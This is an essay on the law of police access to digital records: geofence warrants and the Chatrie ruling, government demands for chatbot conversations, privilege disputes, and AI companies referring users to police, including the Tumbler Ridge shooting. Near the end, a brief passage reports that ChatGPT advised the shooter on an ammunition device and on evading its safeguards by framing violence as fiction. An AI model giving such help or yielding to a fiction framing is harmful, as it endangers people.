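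Pennsylvania's case began with a rape in 2016. The attacker had taken the victim from her home in a rural area, and state police suspected that he had planned the attack. They obtained a warrant for records of Google searches for her name and address during the preceding week. Google found that someone had searched for the address twice, hours before the attack, from an internet connection at the home of John Kurtz, who worked with the victim's husband. The police then matched Kurtz's DNA, and he confessed to this attack and others.

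In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld Kurtz's conviction. Justice David Wecht's lead opinion applied the third-party doctrine. He reasoned that Google tells people it collects their searches and may share them, so someone who searches without taking steps to hide cannot reasonably expect privacy. On that reasoning, the police would not have needed a warrant. However, the opinion did not win a majority, and six months later the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument about location data.

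### What the Supreme Court decided

The Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Six justices agreed that the police had carried out a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, which four others joined. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning.

Kagan treated the case as a stronger version of *Carpenter*. The phone mast records in *Carpenter* located the suspect about 101 times a day, to within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. Location History typically recorded a phone's location 720 times a day and was precise enough to distinguish a doctor's office on the first floor from a flat on the tenth. It also let the police look up who had been at a crime scene or, equally, at a protest march. Because users consulted and edited it themselves, Kagan compared it to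 a personal journal, and to the emails, photographs and calendars that people keep on Google's servers but regard as their own.

The government's main argument was that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. The majority answered that a single trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that a short window hardly limits the police when they can choose it afterwards from a complete record. In any case, the Fourth Amendment sets no minimum amount of information for a search. Kagan repeated an example from an earlier case, in which an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house.

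The government also argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching on Location History. Only about a third of Google's account holders had done so, which seemed to show that people could do without it. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly asked users to turn it on, and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The request did not explain how often or how precisely the service would record their location, or that the government might obtain the data. She also doubted the one-third figure, because the total number of account holders appeared to include many millions of people in countries such as China, where collecting the data was illegal.

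Kagan's deeper objection was to counting users at all. The government's lawyer had said that the case would be much closer if 80 per cent of people used the service. Kagan asked how a user or police officer could know in advance whether an app was popular enough for the Constitution to protect its data, and what would happen if the app later lost popularity. Almost everything on a smartphone requires some kind of opting in, including sending an email or adding a calendar entry. She concluded that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

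#### Gorsuch's property theory

Gorsuch agreed with the majority's result but not its reasoning. He argued that judges cannot reliably tell which expectations of privacy are reasonable, and would drop that test along with the third-party doctrine. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "papers" and "effects", and in the eighteenth century "effects" meant more or less any personal property. He therefore asked whether the data belonged to Chatrie.

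Gorsuch found that the location data belonged to Chatrie. Google's terms called it "your" information and promised to protect it from unauthorised access, and Chatrie could review, edit, export or delete it. Virginia law, like that of many other states, treats computer data as property. Gorsuch also cited *Seymour* for the similar idea that copying a person's search history interferes with their possession of it when police do the copying. Google could use the data too, but that did not change his conclusion, because a driver who hands his keys to a valet still owns the car.

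His theory also goes further than Kagan's on when the search happened. The majority thought it happened when the police acquired the data. Gorsuch thought the government had already searched Chatrie's data when it made Google go through it at the first stage. If he is right, a user whose records Google checked and set aside may also have a claim, though Gorsuch discussed only Chatrie.

#### Alito's dissent

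Justice Samuel Alito's first objection in his dissent was that the ruling would change nothing for Chatrie, who was almost certain to lose under the good-faith exception, and that it concerned a procedure Google had already made obsolete. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only this part of the dissent.

On the merits, Alito argued that Google resembled the bank in *Miller*, because Chatrie gave it his locations in return for a service, Google used them for its own business, including advertising, and it told users that it might share data with the police. He also compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a record of a customer's road trips. Under nineteenth-century law, he argued, a customer who let the agency use that record could not have objected when a grand jury asked for it. He thought *Carpenter* did not help Chatrie because it concerned at least a week of data from a technology that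 nobody could avoid, whereas this case concerned two hours of data from an optional feature. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with much of this. She wrote separately that she did not dispute *Carpenter* itself, but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed movements he made in public.

Alito's strongest point was about consistency. Card payments are hard to avoid too, and a bank statement can reveal someone's psychiatrist, church and political donations, yet under *Miller* the government can still obtain it without a warrant. He asked what would now happen to Amazon purchases, Venmo payments and Google searches. He thought all of these still fell squarely within the third-party doctrine, though no other justice joined that passage. Kagan did not really explain where the new boundary lies, and she may have wanted flexibility in later cases.

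### What remains undecided

A search can still be lawful if the police have a valid warrant, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether this one was valid. It left the Fourth Circuit to decide, for each of the three stages, whether the police showed probable cause for the data they wanted and whether the warrant described the search with enough particularity to prevent a general rummage. The Court also preserved the usual exception that lets police act without a warrant in an emergency.

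The later stages look like the weakest part of the warrant. The officers had promised only to "attempt to narrow down the list" and had given no criteria. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, pointed out that only Google made them narrow it. She would have held at least the later stages unconstitutional because officers, rather than a magistrate, chose whose movements to follow and whose names to learn.

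The Fourth Circuit will hear argument on 9 December 2026. A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged it to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. Kerr expects the court to reject the Fifth Circuit's view that every geofence warrant is invalid, and thinks the case could well return to the Supreme Court (*The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie*, Reason, 2026). Until then, *Smith* remains the law in the Fifth Circuit's three states. Some judges there are refusing to sign warrants because of it. This makes the ruling hard to challenge, because the government must first find a way to appeal a refusal. The Justice Department recently abandoned one such appeal.

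### Are reverse warrants general warrants?

The case for reverse warrants is clearest in the crimes that prompted them. The Denver police were looking for whoever had killed five people, and the Pennsylvania police for a rapist who was later found to have attacked other women. Neither force had a suspect to investigate in the usual way. The searches produced short lists, with eight accounts in Denver and 19 in Midlothian, and the police saw no names at first. Officers who knock on every door near a crime scene probably bother more innocent people than appeared on either list.

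There is also a respectable legal argument for geofence warrants. To issue a warrant, a judge must find that evidence is likely to be in the place the police want to search, but need not find that the owner did anything wrong. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a student newspaper, whose offices police had searched for photographs of a violent protest. Kagan quoted the same case when she explained probable cause. The Midlothian robber seemed to be using a phone, so there was a decent chance that Google had a record of it. Kerr argues that a geofence warrant is lawful if its limits in time and space are narrow enough. He thinks the first stage of the Chatrie warrant passes this test and that it is unclear whether the second does. On this view the 500 million other users matter little, because the police learn nothing about an account if the software checks it and reports nothing.

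Opponents compare these warrants to the general warrants that let British officials search homes and papers without naming a suspect, a practice the Fourth Amendment was meant to end. In *Rights Groups to Supreme Court*, the American Civil Liberties Union argues that geofence searches fall under the same ban and that courts should reject all of them. The police had good reason to think that one of the people near the credit union was a robber, but no reason to suspect any of the others. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in 1979, when it held that a warrant to search a tavern did not allow officers to search every customer there. Opponents would add that police using a reverse warrant work in the wrong order, because they search everyone's records first and find their grounds for suspicion in the results.

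Reverse warrants are also harder to defend as a last resort for terrible crimes when there are more than 11,000 in one year. That is routine use, and the Stored Communications Act does not limit them to crimes like murder and rape. The cases that reach the highest courts may also make the technique look better than it is, because they generally involve guilty defendants with a reason to appeal. Someone like Molina, who was released after a week, has no conviction to appeal.

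The total ban in *Smith* seems hard to defend, mainly because it depends on the size of the company's database. Under its logic, the same request would be more acceptable if Google had fewer customers, although the police would learn exactly as much about the people on the list. But Jackson's objection is strong, and the police could easily meet it by going back to the magistrate before each stage. A court that required this, along with tight limits on place and time, would allow something like the first stage in Midlothian and forbid what the officers tried next. It would still have to decide how many innocent people a lawful list may include, and no court has yet given a number.

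### Applying Chatrie to prompts

Much of Kagan's reasoning applies to conversation logs. If the man with the lump in his neck reopens an old chat to find the letter ChatGPT drafted to his lender, he is using the log much as others use their saved emails and documents. He chose to install the app, but under *Chatrie* he does not give up his privacy by doing so. It also would not matter that the police wanted only one prompt, given what the majority said about small amounts of information.

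*Chatrie* also weakens the argument that OpenAI is the recipient of his messages, like the bank in *Miller*, rather than just their carrier, like the email provider in *Warshak*. Google collected Chatrie's locations itself and used them to improve its products and target advertising, yet the majority still protected them. Gorsuch's theory may suit prompts even better than location data, since a typed conversation is closer to "papers" in the ordinary sense.

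A prosecutor would first point out that the holding covers only location information, and would probably then turn to the question of sharing. The majority said that Chatrie had not shared his movements "in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use" them. His phone sent them out while he was doing something else. The man with the lump typed his question so that OpenAI's system would use it. A defence lawyer could reply that he wanted a program to answer him and never wanted an employee to read what he wrote, but no Supreme Court decision settles whether that difference matters. OpenAI also discloses that it may monitor content and give data to the authorities, whereas Kagan criticised Google for leaving this kind of information out of its request. Her broader argument about the ordinary use of phones does not depend on that omission, though it may be less help to someone typing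 at a desktop computer.

Most courts that follow *Chatrie* will probably require a warrant for prompts. Otherwise they would have to explain why a letter is private when someone saves it in Google's cloud but not when they draft it with ChatGPT. *Kurtz* shows that some judges would have accepted that distinction before June 2026, and Justice Alito evidently still would.

It is harder to say what a valid reverse prompt warrant would look like. A geofence warrant covers a set area and time, and the police usually know that the culprit was there then. For a prompt, they need some reason to believe that the culprit typed it. The investigators with the Sherlock Holmes prompt had a reason, because their suspect had described the prompt to an undercover agent. In *Seymour*, probable cause was so doubtful because the Denver police were only guessing that the arsonists had looked up the address. The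 guess would be weaker still if they asked an AI company for everyone who had discussed setting fire to a house, since novelists and worried homeowners do that too. A language model could run such a search by meaning instead of by exact words, and a magistrate would find it very difficult to predict whom it would catch.

Removing names at the first stage would also protect people much less with conversations than with location data. A few coordinates near a credit union may not identify anyone, but a conversation often does, just as some AOL users were identified from searches labeled only by number. If officers could read the surrounding messages of nine unnamed users before choosing three to identify, they might learn about all nine people's illnesses and debts and work out who several of them were.

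Early rulings on these questions may not help defendants much. In *Smith* and *Seymour*, as in *Warshak* before them, judges found or assumed a constitutional violation but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police could not have known at the time that the searches were unlawful. This good-faith exception is likely to apply again whenever the police seek a new kind of record and the law is still unsettled. The first people whom the police identify by their prompts will therefore probably stay convicted, even if a court later decides that the warrants were invalid.

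## Government demands for chatbot conversations

Governments were already asking OpenAI for user data in early 2024, more than two years before *Chatrie*. The number of requests is still small for a service this large, but it is now growing faster than the user base.

### The published counts

OpenAI received a total of 37 government requests in the first half of 2024, 71 in the second half, and 309 in the second half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026. The table separates content requests, such as search warrants, non-content requests, such as subpoenas, and emergency requests, which come without a court order. "Met" means that OpenAI released some data, and the accounts are those whose data it released. A dash marks a missing figure.

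| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 received, 18 met, 49 accounts | 8 received, 6 met, 11 accounts | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 received, 43 met, 114 accounts | 13 received, 10 met, 17 accounts | 1 received, 1 met, 1 account |
| January–June 2025 | – | – | – |
| July–December 2025 | 224 received, 146 met, 307 accounts | 75 received, 62 met, 84 accounts | 10 received, 1 met, 1 account |
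| January–June 2026 | 620 received | 146 received | 28 received |

In 2025, government requests grew about as fast as ChatGPT's weekly users. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, four times as many as a year earlier (Shibu, *OpenAI Made More Money in the First Six Months of the Year*, 2025). Requests in the second half of 2025 were a little over four times those of a year before. But requests then multiplied by 2.6 in the next six months, while weekly users rose by only half, from 800 million (OpenAI, *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy*, 2025) to the latest count of 1.2 billion.

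Riana Pfefferkorn, who writes about surveillance law at Stanford, argued in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* in October 2025 that once investigators learn a company can produce a certain kind of record, other agencies start asking for it too. Geofence warrants to Google followed that pattern and eventually reached thousands a year, though OpenAI still receives far fewer demands.

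In late 2025, OpenAI released data for 83 per cent of content requests and 65 per cent of non-content requests. Content requests may succeed more often because a judge has usually checked a warrant before it reaches the company, but may not have checked a subpoena. These figures don't show how often OpenAI refused, since it may also have found no matching account, or the agency may have dropped the request. OpenAI was much stricter about emergency requests, releasing data in one case out of ten.

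Anthropic received no government requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two content requests covering eight accounts and provided data for both. It also received 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts and provided data for seven of them. Governments also asked it to preserve the data of 29 accounts, which may include some of the same ones, while they prepared their paperwork. OpenAI's half-yearly reports leave out preservation requests, so nobody outside the company can tell how many deleted chats the company has kept because of them.

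Google, Meta and Microsoft have long published company-wide totals of government demands for user data. These totals combine services such as email, cloud storage and social media, so they reveal little about demands for Gemini, Meta AI or Copilot conversations.

### What the counts leave out

The US government does not let companies publish the exact number of national-security demands they receive. OpenAI therefore reports a range that combines orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can require it to hand over content, with national security letters, which are used to get limited information about a user's identity. For the second half of 2025, it reported 0 to 249 demands affecting 0 to 249 accounts. The top of that range is nearly as large as the total number of ordinary requests OpenAI received in those six months. Anthropic, which publishes its figure after a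 one-year delay, reported a range of 0 to 99 for 2024.

If the upper limit is accurate, the government did not use orders of these kinds to collect the conversations of millions of OpenAI's users in late 2025, in the way the NSA once collected telephone records. But OpenAI does not explain whether it counts an account as affected when software searches it and finds nothing, so the limit may not rule out a search of every account. Yahoo reportedly used software to search all its customers' mail.

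Police can also take a suspect's phone, unlock it and read the conversations in the ChatGPT app, as officers did in the vandalism case in the first section. They can do this without contacting OpenAI, so these searches don't appear in the counts. The Congressional Research Service lists arson, child exploitation and fraud among the other offences in which investigators have sought or used chat histories. In a prosecution over the fires that burned Pacific Palisades in Los Angeles, the charging documents quote the defendant asking ChatGPT whether someone is at fault if a fire starts "because of your cigarettes".

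The number of requests is also a poor measure of how many people are affected. OpenAI disclosed data from 84 accounts in response to the 62 content requests it met in late 2025, but a single account may contain years of conversations, many of them about other people. A reverse warrant would count as one request even if OpenAI had to search every log it holds. OpenAI doesn't disclose in its half-yearly reports which governments made the requests or what crimes they were investigating, so readers can't distinguish a murder inquiry from an inquiry into a protest.

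The counts also exclude information that OpenAI discloses without a request. In the first half of 2026, it made 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, about 160 for every government request it received.

### The Sherlock Holmes warrant

In the best-documented demand for prompts, agents of Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of the Department of Homeland Security, asked OpenAI to identify whoever had written about Sherlock Holmes. They were looking for the administrator of several child-abuse sites on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. While chatting online with an undercover agent, the administrator had mentioned that he used ChatGPT and pasted in some of his prompts and some of the answers.

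The ChatGPT material he shared had nothing to do with the crimes. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reports that, besides the question about Holmes and Q from *Star Trek*, he shared a sample from a comic poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump. But the material was distinctive, and the warrant described the user by the Holmes prompt, ChatGPT's replies and an approximate date, 18 April 2025. The replies probably narrowed the search most. Two people who ask ChatGPT the same question usually get differently worded answers, so a long reply can identify one conversation almost as well as a serial number.

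According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant demanded records for April 2025 that would identify the user, including names, login details, IP addresses and session history. Thomas Brewster's *Forbes* article *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (2025), which revealed the case and is quoted by Pfefferkorn, also lists details of the user's other conversations and payment data among the records demanded. OpenAI complied by sending a spreadsheet, the contents of which are not public.

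It is unclear whether investigators identified anyone from the prompts. According to the affidavit supporting the warrant, they knew only a username. But Gizmodo, summarising *Forbes*, wrote that they had not asked for identifying information because they believed they already knew who the user was. He had told the undercover agent where he had lived, which restaurant he liked and that he was too heavy to join the military. Military recruiters confirmed that a man who fitted the description had been over the weight limit. The Congressional Research Service described the warrant's terms, so its account of what the government demanded is probably right. The agents may have wanted OpenAI's records to confirm a name they had already found through ordinary detective work, but the public accounts do not settle this.

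Even critics of reverse warrants thought this one was reasonable. Jennifer Lynch, a digital-rights lawyer, told *Forbes* that it looked properly limited to one user. Pfefferkorn agreed. The affidavit gave good reason to connect that user with the sites, she said, and nobody else was likely to have entered the same prompt and received the same long replies. She contrasted it with a warrant for everyone who had searched for a street address, which might identify an arsonist but also party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza courier.

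Pfefferkorn was worried about the capability itself. If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt and a reply, it can presumably list every account that entered some other prompt. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* reports that OpenAI stores tens of billions of conversations in the ordinary course of business. It also describes copyright litigation in which the company offered to use search terms to pick out the relevant conversations from a sample of 20 million, so OpenAI can evidently search text on that scale. Pfefferkorn asked whether it can do the same across all its logs, how far back, and at what cost, but OpenAI does not seem to have answered in public. The Holmes warrant included a date, which may have made the account much easier to find.

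She also asked whether OpenAI would fight a warrant targeting people who had asked about protests or abortion, and whether Sam Altman's ties to the Trump administration would influence its decision. The Holmes case doesn't show what OpenAI would do then, because no company would want to protect the suspect in that case.

Damien Diggs, a former US attorney, expects "a lot more warrants" like the Holmes warrant, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025). No other has become as well known. There may be few others, or some may still be sealed, as the Holmes warrant was until a court in Maine released it.

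### Prompts from a known suspect

In January 2026 the FBI obtained a warrant for one man's conversations with Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's xAI. The man is accused of a long campaign of harassment against the husband of a woman he exercised with, including false reports to the husband's employer and threats in the husband's name. The FBI received prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. Investigators also allege that he used Grok to write one of the reports to the employer.

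This was an ordinary targeted demand, but it shows how much an assistant's log can add to what email reveals. An inbox might have contained the finished complaint, but the Grok log could also contain his instructions for writing it.

*The Washington Post* found "a growing number of Americans" whose private conversations with chatbots had become public through court files, as quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026).

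### Does the Stored Communications Act cover a chatbot?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers two kinds of company. Electronic communication services, such as email providers, let people send and receive messages. Remote computing services, such as cloud-storage companies, store or process the public's data. The Act protects someone's chats only if the AI company fits at least one of these descriptions and a prompt counts as a communication even though only a machine receives it.

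Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado, who both specialise in surveillance law, argue that a prompt is the content of a communication "even if there is no second party or communicant". Pfefferkorn quotes them in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* and adds that courts have applied the same body of law to website visits for more than 20 years. A browser and a server exchange information with no human at the server's end, and judges have readily called this an electronic communication. They have argued more about what counts as content, but have accepted search queries and the text people type into online forms, which look very similar to prompts. The assistant's reply should count as content too, since it conveys the substance of the exchange.

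Federal investigators seem to agree, because the affidavit for the Holmes warrant relied on the Act. Pfefferkorn admits that this is weak evidence, since the agent may have copied the wording from an old warrant application for someone's email.

The argument that the Stored Communications Act protects chatbot conversations looks weaker when AI companies also use those conversations for training. The Act protects material held by a remote computing service only if the company keeps it solely to provide storage or computer processing, and has no right to look at it to provide other services. Answering a prompt is surely computer processing, but training the next model on it, as OpenAI does unless the user opts out, is harder to describe that way. A California appeals court used similar reasoning about social-media companies in July 2024. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the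 Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, protested that the ruling had destroyed protections users had relied on for decades. Federal judges do not have to follow that court, but prosecutors could borrow its reasoning. Diggs noted a similar constitutional argument, that users lose their privacy because the company trains on what they write.

Which of the two descriptions fits also matters because the text of the Act lets the government obtain content from a remote computing service with a subpoena or court order, as long as it notifies the user. The Sixth Circuit held in *Warshak* that the Constitution nonetheless requires a warrant for email, and technology companies have generally insisted on warrants for content ever since. OpenAI requires one for chats. But xAI's policy, as Pfefferkorn quotes it, requires only "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order,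 or warrant", which could allow disclosure without a warrant.

On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ruled that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The ruling came in a lawsuit and did not involve a police demand. Survivors and witnesses of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing the company together with the provincial government, and OpenAI wanted to keep the killer's conversations out of the public court file. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley ordered most of them released on 8 December, except for advice on weapons and explosives. She also rejected an argument based on Canadian privacy law, noting that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the logs; the killer is dead, and the province opposed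 keeping them secret.

Corley ruled only that OpenAI had not met its burden of proving that the Act covers a chatbot, so a better argument might succeed in a later case. Still, prosecutors and civil litigants will certainly quote the ruling.

If a higher court decided that the Act does not apply, police would probably still need a warrant for most chats under the reasoning in *Chatrie*. But AI companies would not be covered by the Act's ban on volunteering users' messages, and the Constitution does not restrain a private company acting on its own initiative. A company could sell conversations or hand them over at an official's informal request, limited only by its own promises and other privacy laws. For anyone worried about bulk access, losing this ban seems worse than losing the Act's warrant rule.

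According to Pfefferkorn, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that the Act probably does not authorise reverse searches of any kind. If he is right, the legal basis for warrants like the one about Holmes is weaker the more clearly the Act covers AI companies.

### The copyright case that kept deleted chats

The largest court-ordered disclosure of chatbot conversations so far came in a civil copyright lawsuit. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles without permission, and they wanted the conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their work.

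On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting records that might be relevant. The order covered temporary chats and output sent to businesses that build on OpenAI's models, both of which the company normally deleted after 30 days, as Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. Aidan Hunt, a user who had given ChatGPT sensitive personal and commercial information, objected that the court had created a nationwide mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected his claim, according to *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*. In June Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, kept the order in force. OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended that September.

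Hunt's description went too far, since no official was reading anyone's conversations. But for about four months, chats that users thought they had deleted still existed, only because of a dispute over newspaper articles. An agency with a warrant could have asked for them.

The publishers then asked for the conversations themselves. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, but later wanted to hand over only those that matched search terms related to the publishers' work. In November, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. According to Pearl Cohen, she reasoned that even a conversation that copied nothing could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a licence. Law360 (2025) reported that she also thought existing court orders and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" protected users well enough.

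Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, as Lee (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*. He accepted that users had a privacy interest, but thought the harm was reduced because the sample was small compared with tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with the material. He also noted that users had voluntarily submitted their conversations to OpenAI. The same idea underlies the third-party doctrine, though Stein was deciding what one company must show another, not what the police may take.

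The sample left out temporary and deleted chats, according to Anderson Kill. Christakis reports that within three months of the original order, the publishers were demanding a further 108 million de-identified conversations. That is the number they asked for, which may differ from the number they received.

Removing names from the 20 million conversations gives users some protection, but reporters identified Thelma Arnold from search logs that AOL had released without names. Conversations can easily contain more identifying clues than searches. The copy held by the publishers' lawyers and experts also lacks some of the usual legal protections. The Stored Communications Act regulates service providers, so it would not obviously stop a prosecutor from demanding that copy. The protective order might, and demanding it would be an awkward way to obtain material that OpenAI holds with the names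 attached. No government is known to have tried this.

Ordinary litigants usually have a harder time obtaining chats than the publishers, who were suing OpenAI over its own product. *From Prompt to Production*, an article for Colorado lawyers, argues that the Act probably bars civil subpoenas to AI companies for the content of a customer's chats. A divorcing spouse would therefore have to demand the conversations from the other spouse, not from OpenAI. That argument depends on the Act applying to ChatGPT, which OpenAI failed to show in Corley's court. OpenAI (2026) has a procedure for civil requests and says it will produce only what the law permits and, where it can, notify users first.

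### Heppner and Warner

Even a relevant, lawfully obtained conversation can be off limits because the law treats it as confidential. Two federal courts considered this question on 10 February 2026 and reached different results.

Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud in New York, used Claude to work through his defence before his arrest. Agents with a warrant seized his devices and found 31 documents he had made this way. His lawyers invoked attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communication between a client and a lawyer, and the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* (2026) explains that Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both arguments because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's own lawyers had not told him to use it. Rakoff also thought Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's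 privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to government authorities.

The other case, *Warner*, was a Michigan civil suit in which a woman represented herself with help from ChatGPT. The court held that her queries and ChatGPT's replies were protected, according to the International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split*.

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, so her research was a lawyer's preparation, unlike Heppner's. Work-product protection also generally survives sharing material with an outsider who is not an opponent, whereas sharing a secret with any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege. But the judges do seem to disagree about whether an AI assistant is only a tool, so that typing into it is like writing in a notebook, or whether every prompt is a disclosure to an outside company.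 On the second view, Rakoff's reasoning about the privacy policy could apply to almost anyone who uses a consumer chatbot.

In June 2026 Rhonda Fischer, a New York state judge, blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit because they were legal research and preparation for litigation, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). This protection is narrow. It might help the man with the lump in his neck if his lender sued him and he asked ChatGPT how to respond, but it would not cover what he had already written about the lump, the doctor's bill or the missed payments.

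## When AI companies report users to the police

In most of the cases so far, investigators went to the company, but AI companies also go to the police when a conversation suggests that somebody may get hurt. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). By comparison, governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests in the first half of the year.

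### From a flag to a referral

Suppose a man writes to ChatGPT that he is going to shoot his former boss. Under the process described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers and reasoning models first check what users write and how they behave for signs of a threat. If they flag the conversation, a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding messages and considers any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the man or pass the case on.

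Staff investigate a small share of cases in more depth and rate the risk against "structured criteria" that OpenAI does not list. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a victim, a weapon or a date.

If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a company that reports a user's conversation to the police would normally rely on the Act's emergency exception. OpenAI's promise to notify users applies to government demands, so it does not obviously cover reports that the company initiates. Users can appeal a ban, but the police would still have the conversation even if the appeal succeeded.

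Anthropic's standard looks broader than the Act's emergency exception, which does not mention property. Its privacy policy allows disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person "or to property", as quoted in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026).

Neither company has told the public much about results. OpenAI gave its figure of 200 without saying which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo points out that it has not said which numbers the report will contain.

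The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarises some of Anthropic's referrals, which came to light when the *San Francisco Standard* obtained police records. Anthropic made at least nine reports to San Francisco police in 2026 about threats to its own staff and offices, five of them based on messages to Claude or customer support. In all five, it gave the police identifying details, sometimes even when its own security staff doubted the threat. One user told Claude they would bring 20 pounds of explosive to the office that afternoon. Anthropic reported this the next day, and its analyst told the police he did not find the threat credible because no attack had happened. A man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. He later said the company had been right to report him.

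Most employers would report threats like these, so the records are weak evidence of how Anthropic treats threats against other people. They do show that a conversation can reach the police even when the company doubts the danger.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small northern British Columbia town of Tumbler Ridge who had been discussing gun violence with ChatGPT. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that her posts alarmed staff enough for them to consider calling the police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, according to *Before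 Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a summary of press reports by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company. OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy later wrote to the Canadian government that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI also told the *Globe and Mail* that too many police referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

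Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

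Four Canadian ministers met OpenAI's representatives two weeks later and called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring users to police some months earlier. Users no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would now refer the account it had banned in June, she wrote. She also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users and regular reviews of the thresholds at which the software flags violence. The AI minister's office replied that it was studying the letter.

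The promise about the June account is easy to make in hindsight. Under the looser rule, OpenAI would also report other people to the police who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone, and it has not said how many of them there are.

That spring Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. DW reported that David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that the province and victims' families have since filed dozens of negligence lawsuits in California.

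The lawsuits are about ChatGPT's replies as well as OpenAI's failure to alert the police. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on improving a 3D-printed ammunition device, and on getting around its own safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. If so, OpenAI could also have intervened by preventing ChatGPT from giving that advice.

On 3 December, Judge Corley ordered most of the logs released. She called OpenAI's request to seal everything "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already described many of the conversations. She also refused to remove possible sexual content, writing that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental-health problems. The Canadian Press reports that the two sides have 14 days to meet about how to seal the passages on weapons. If the released logs include conversations from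 the first account, outsiders will be able to judge how alarming they looked in June 2025.

### Strasbourg and Florida

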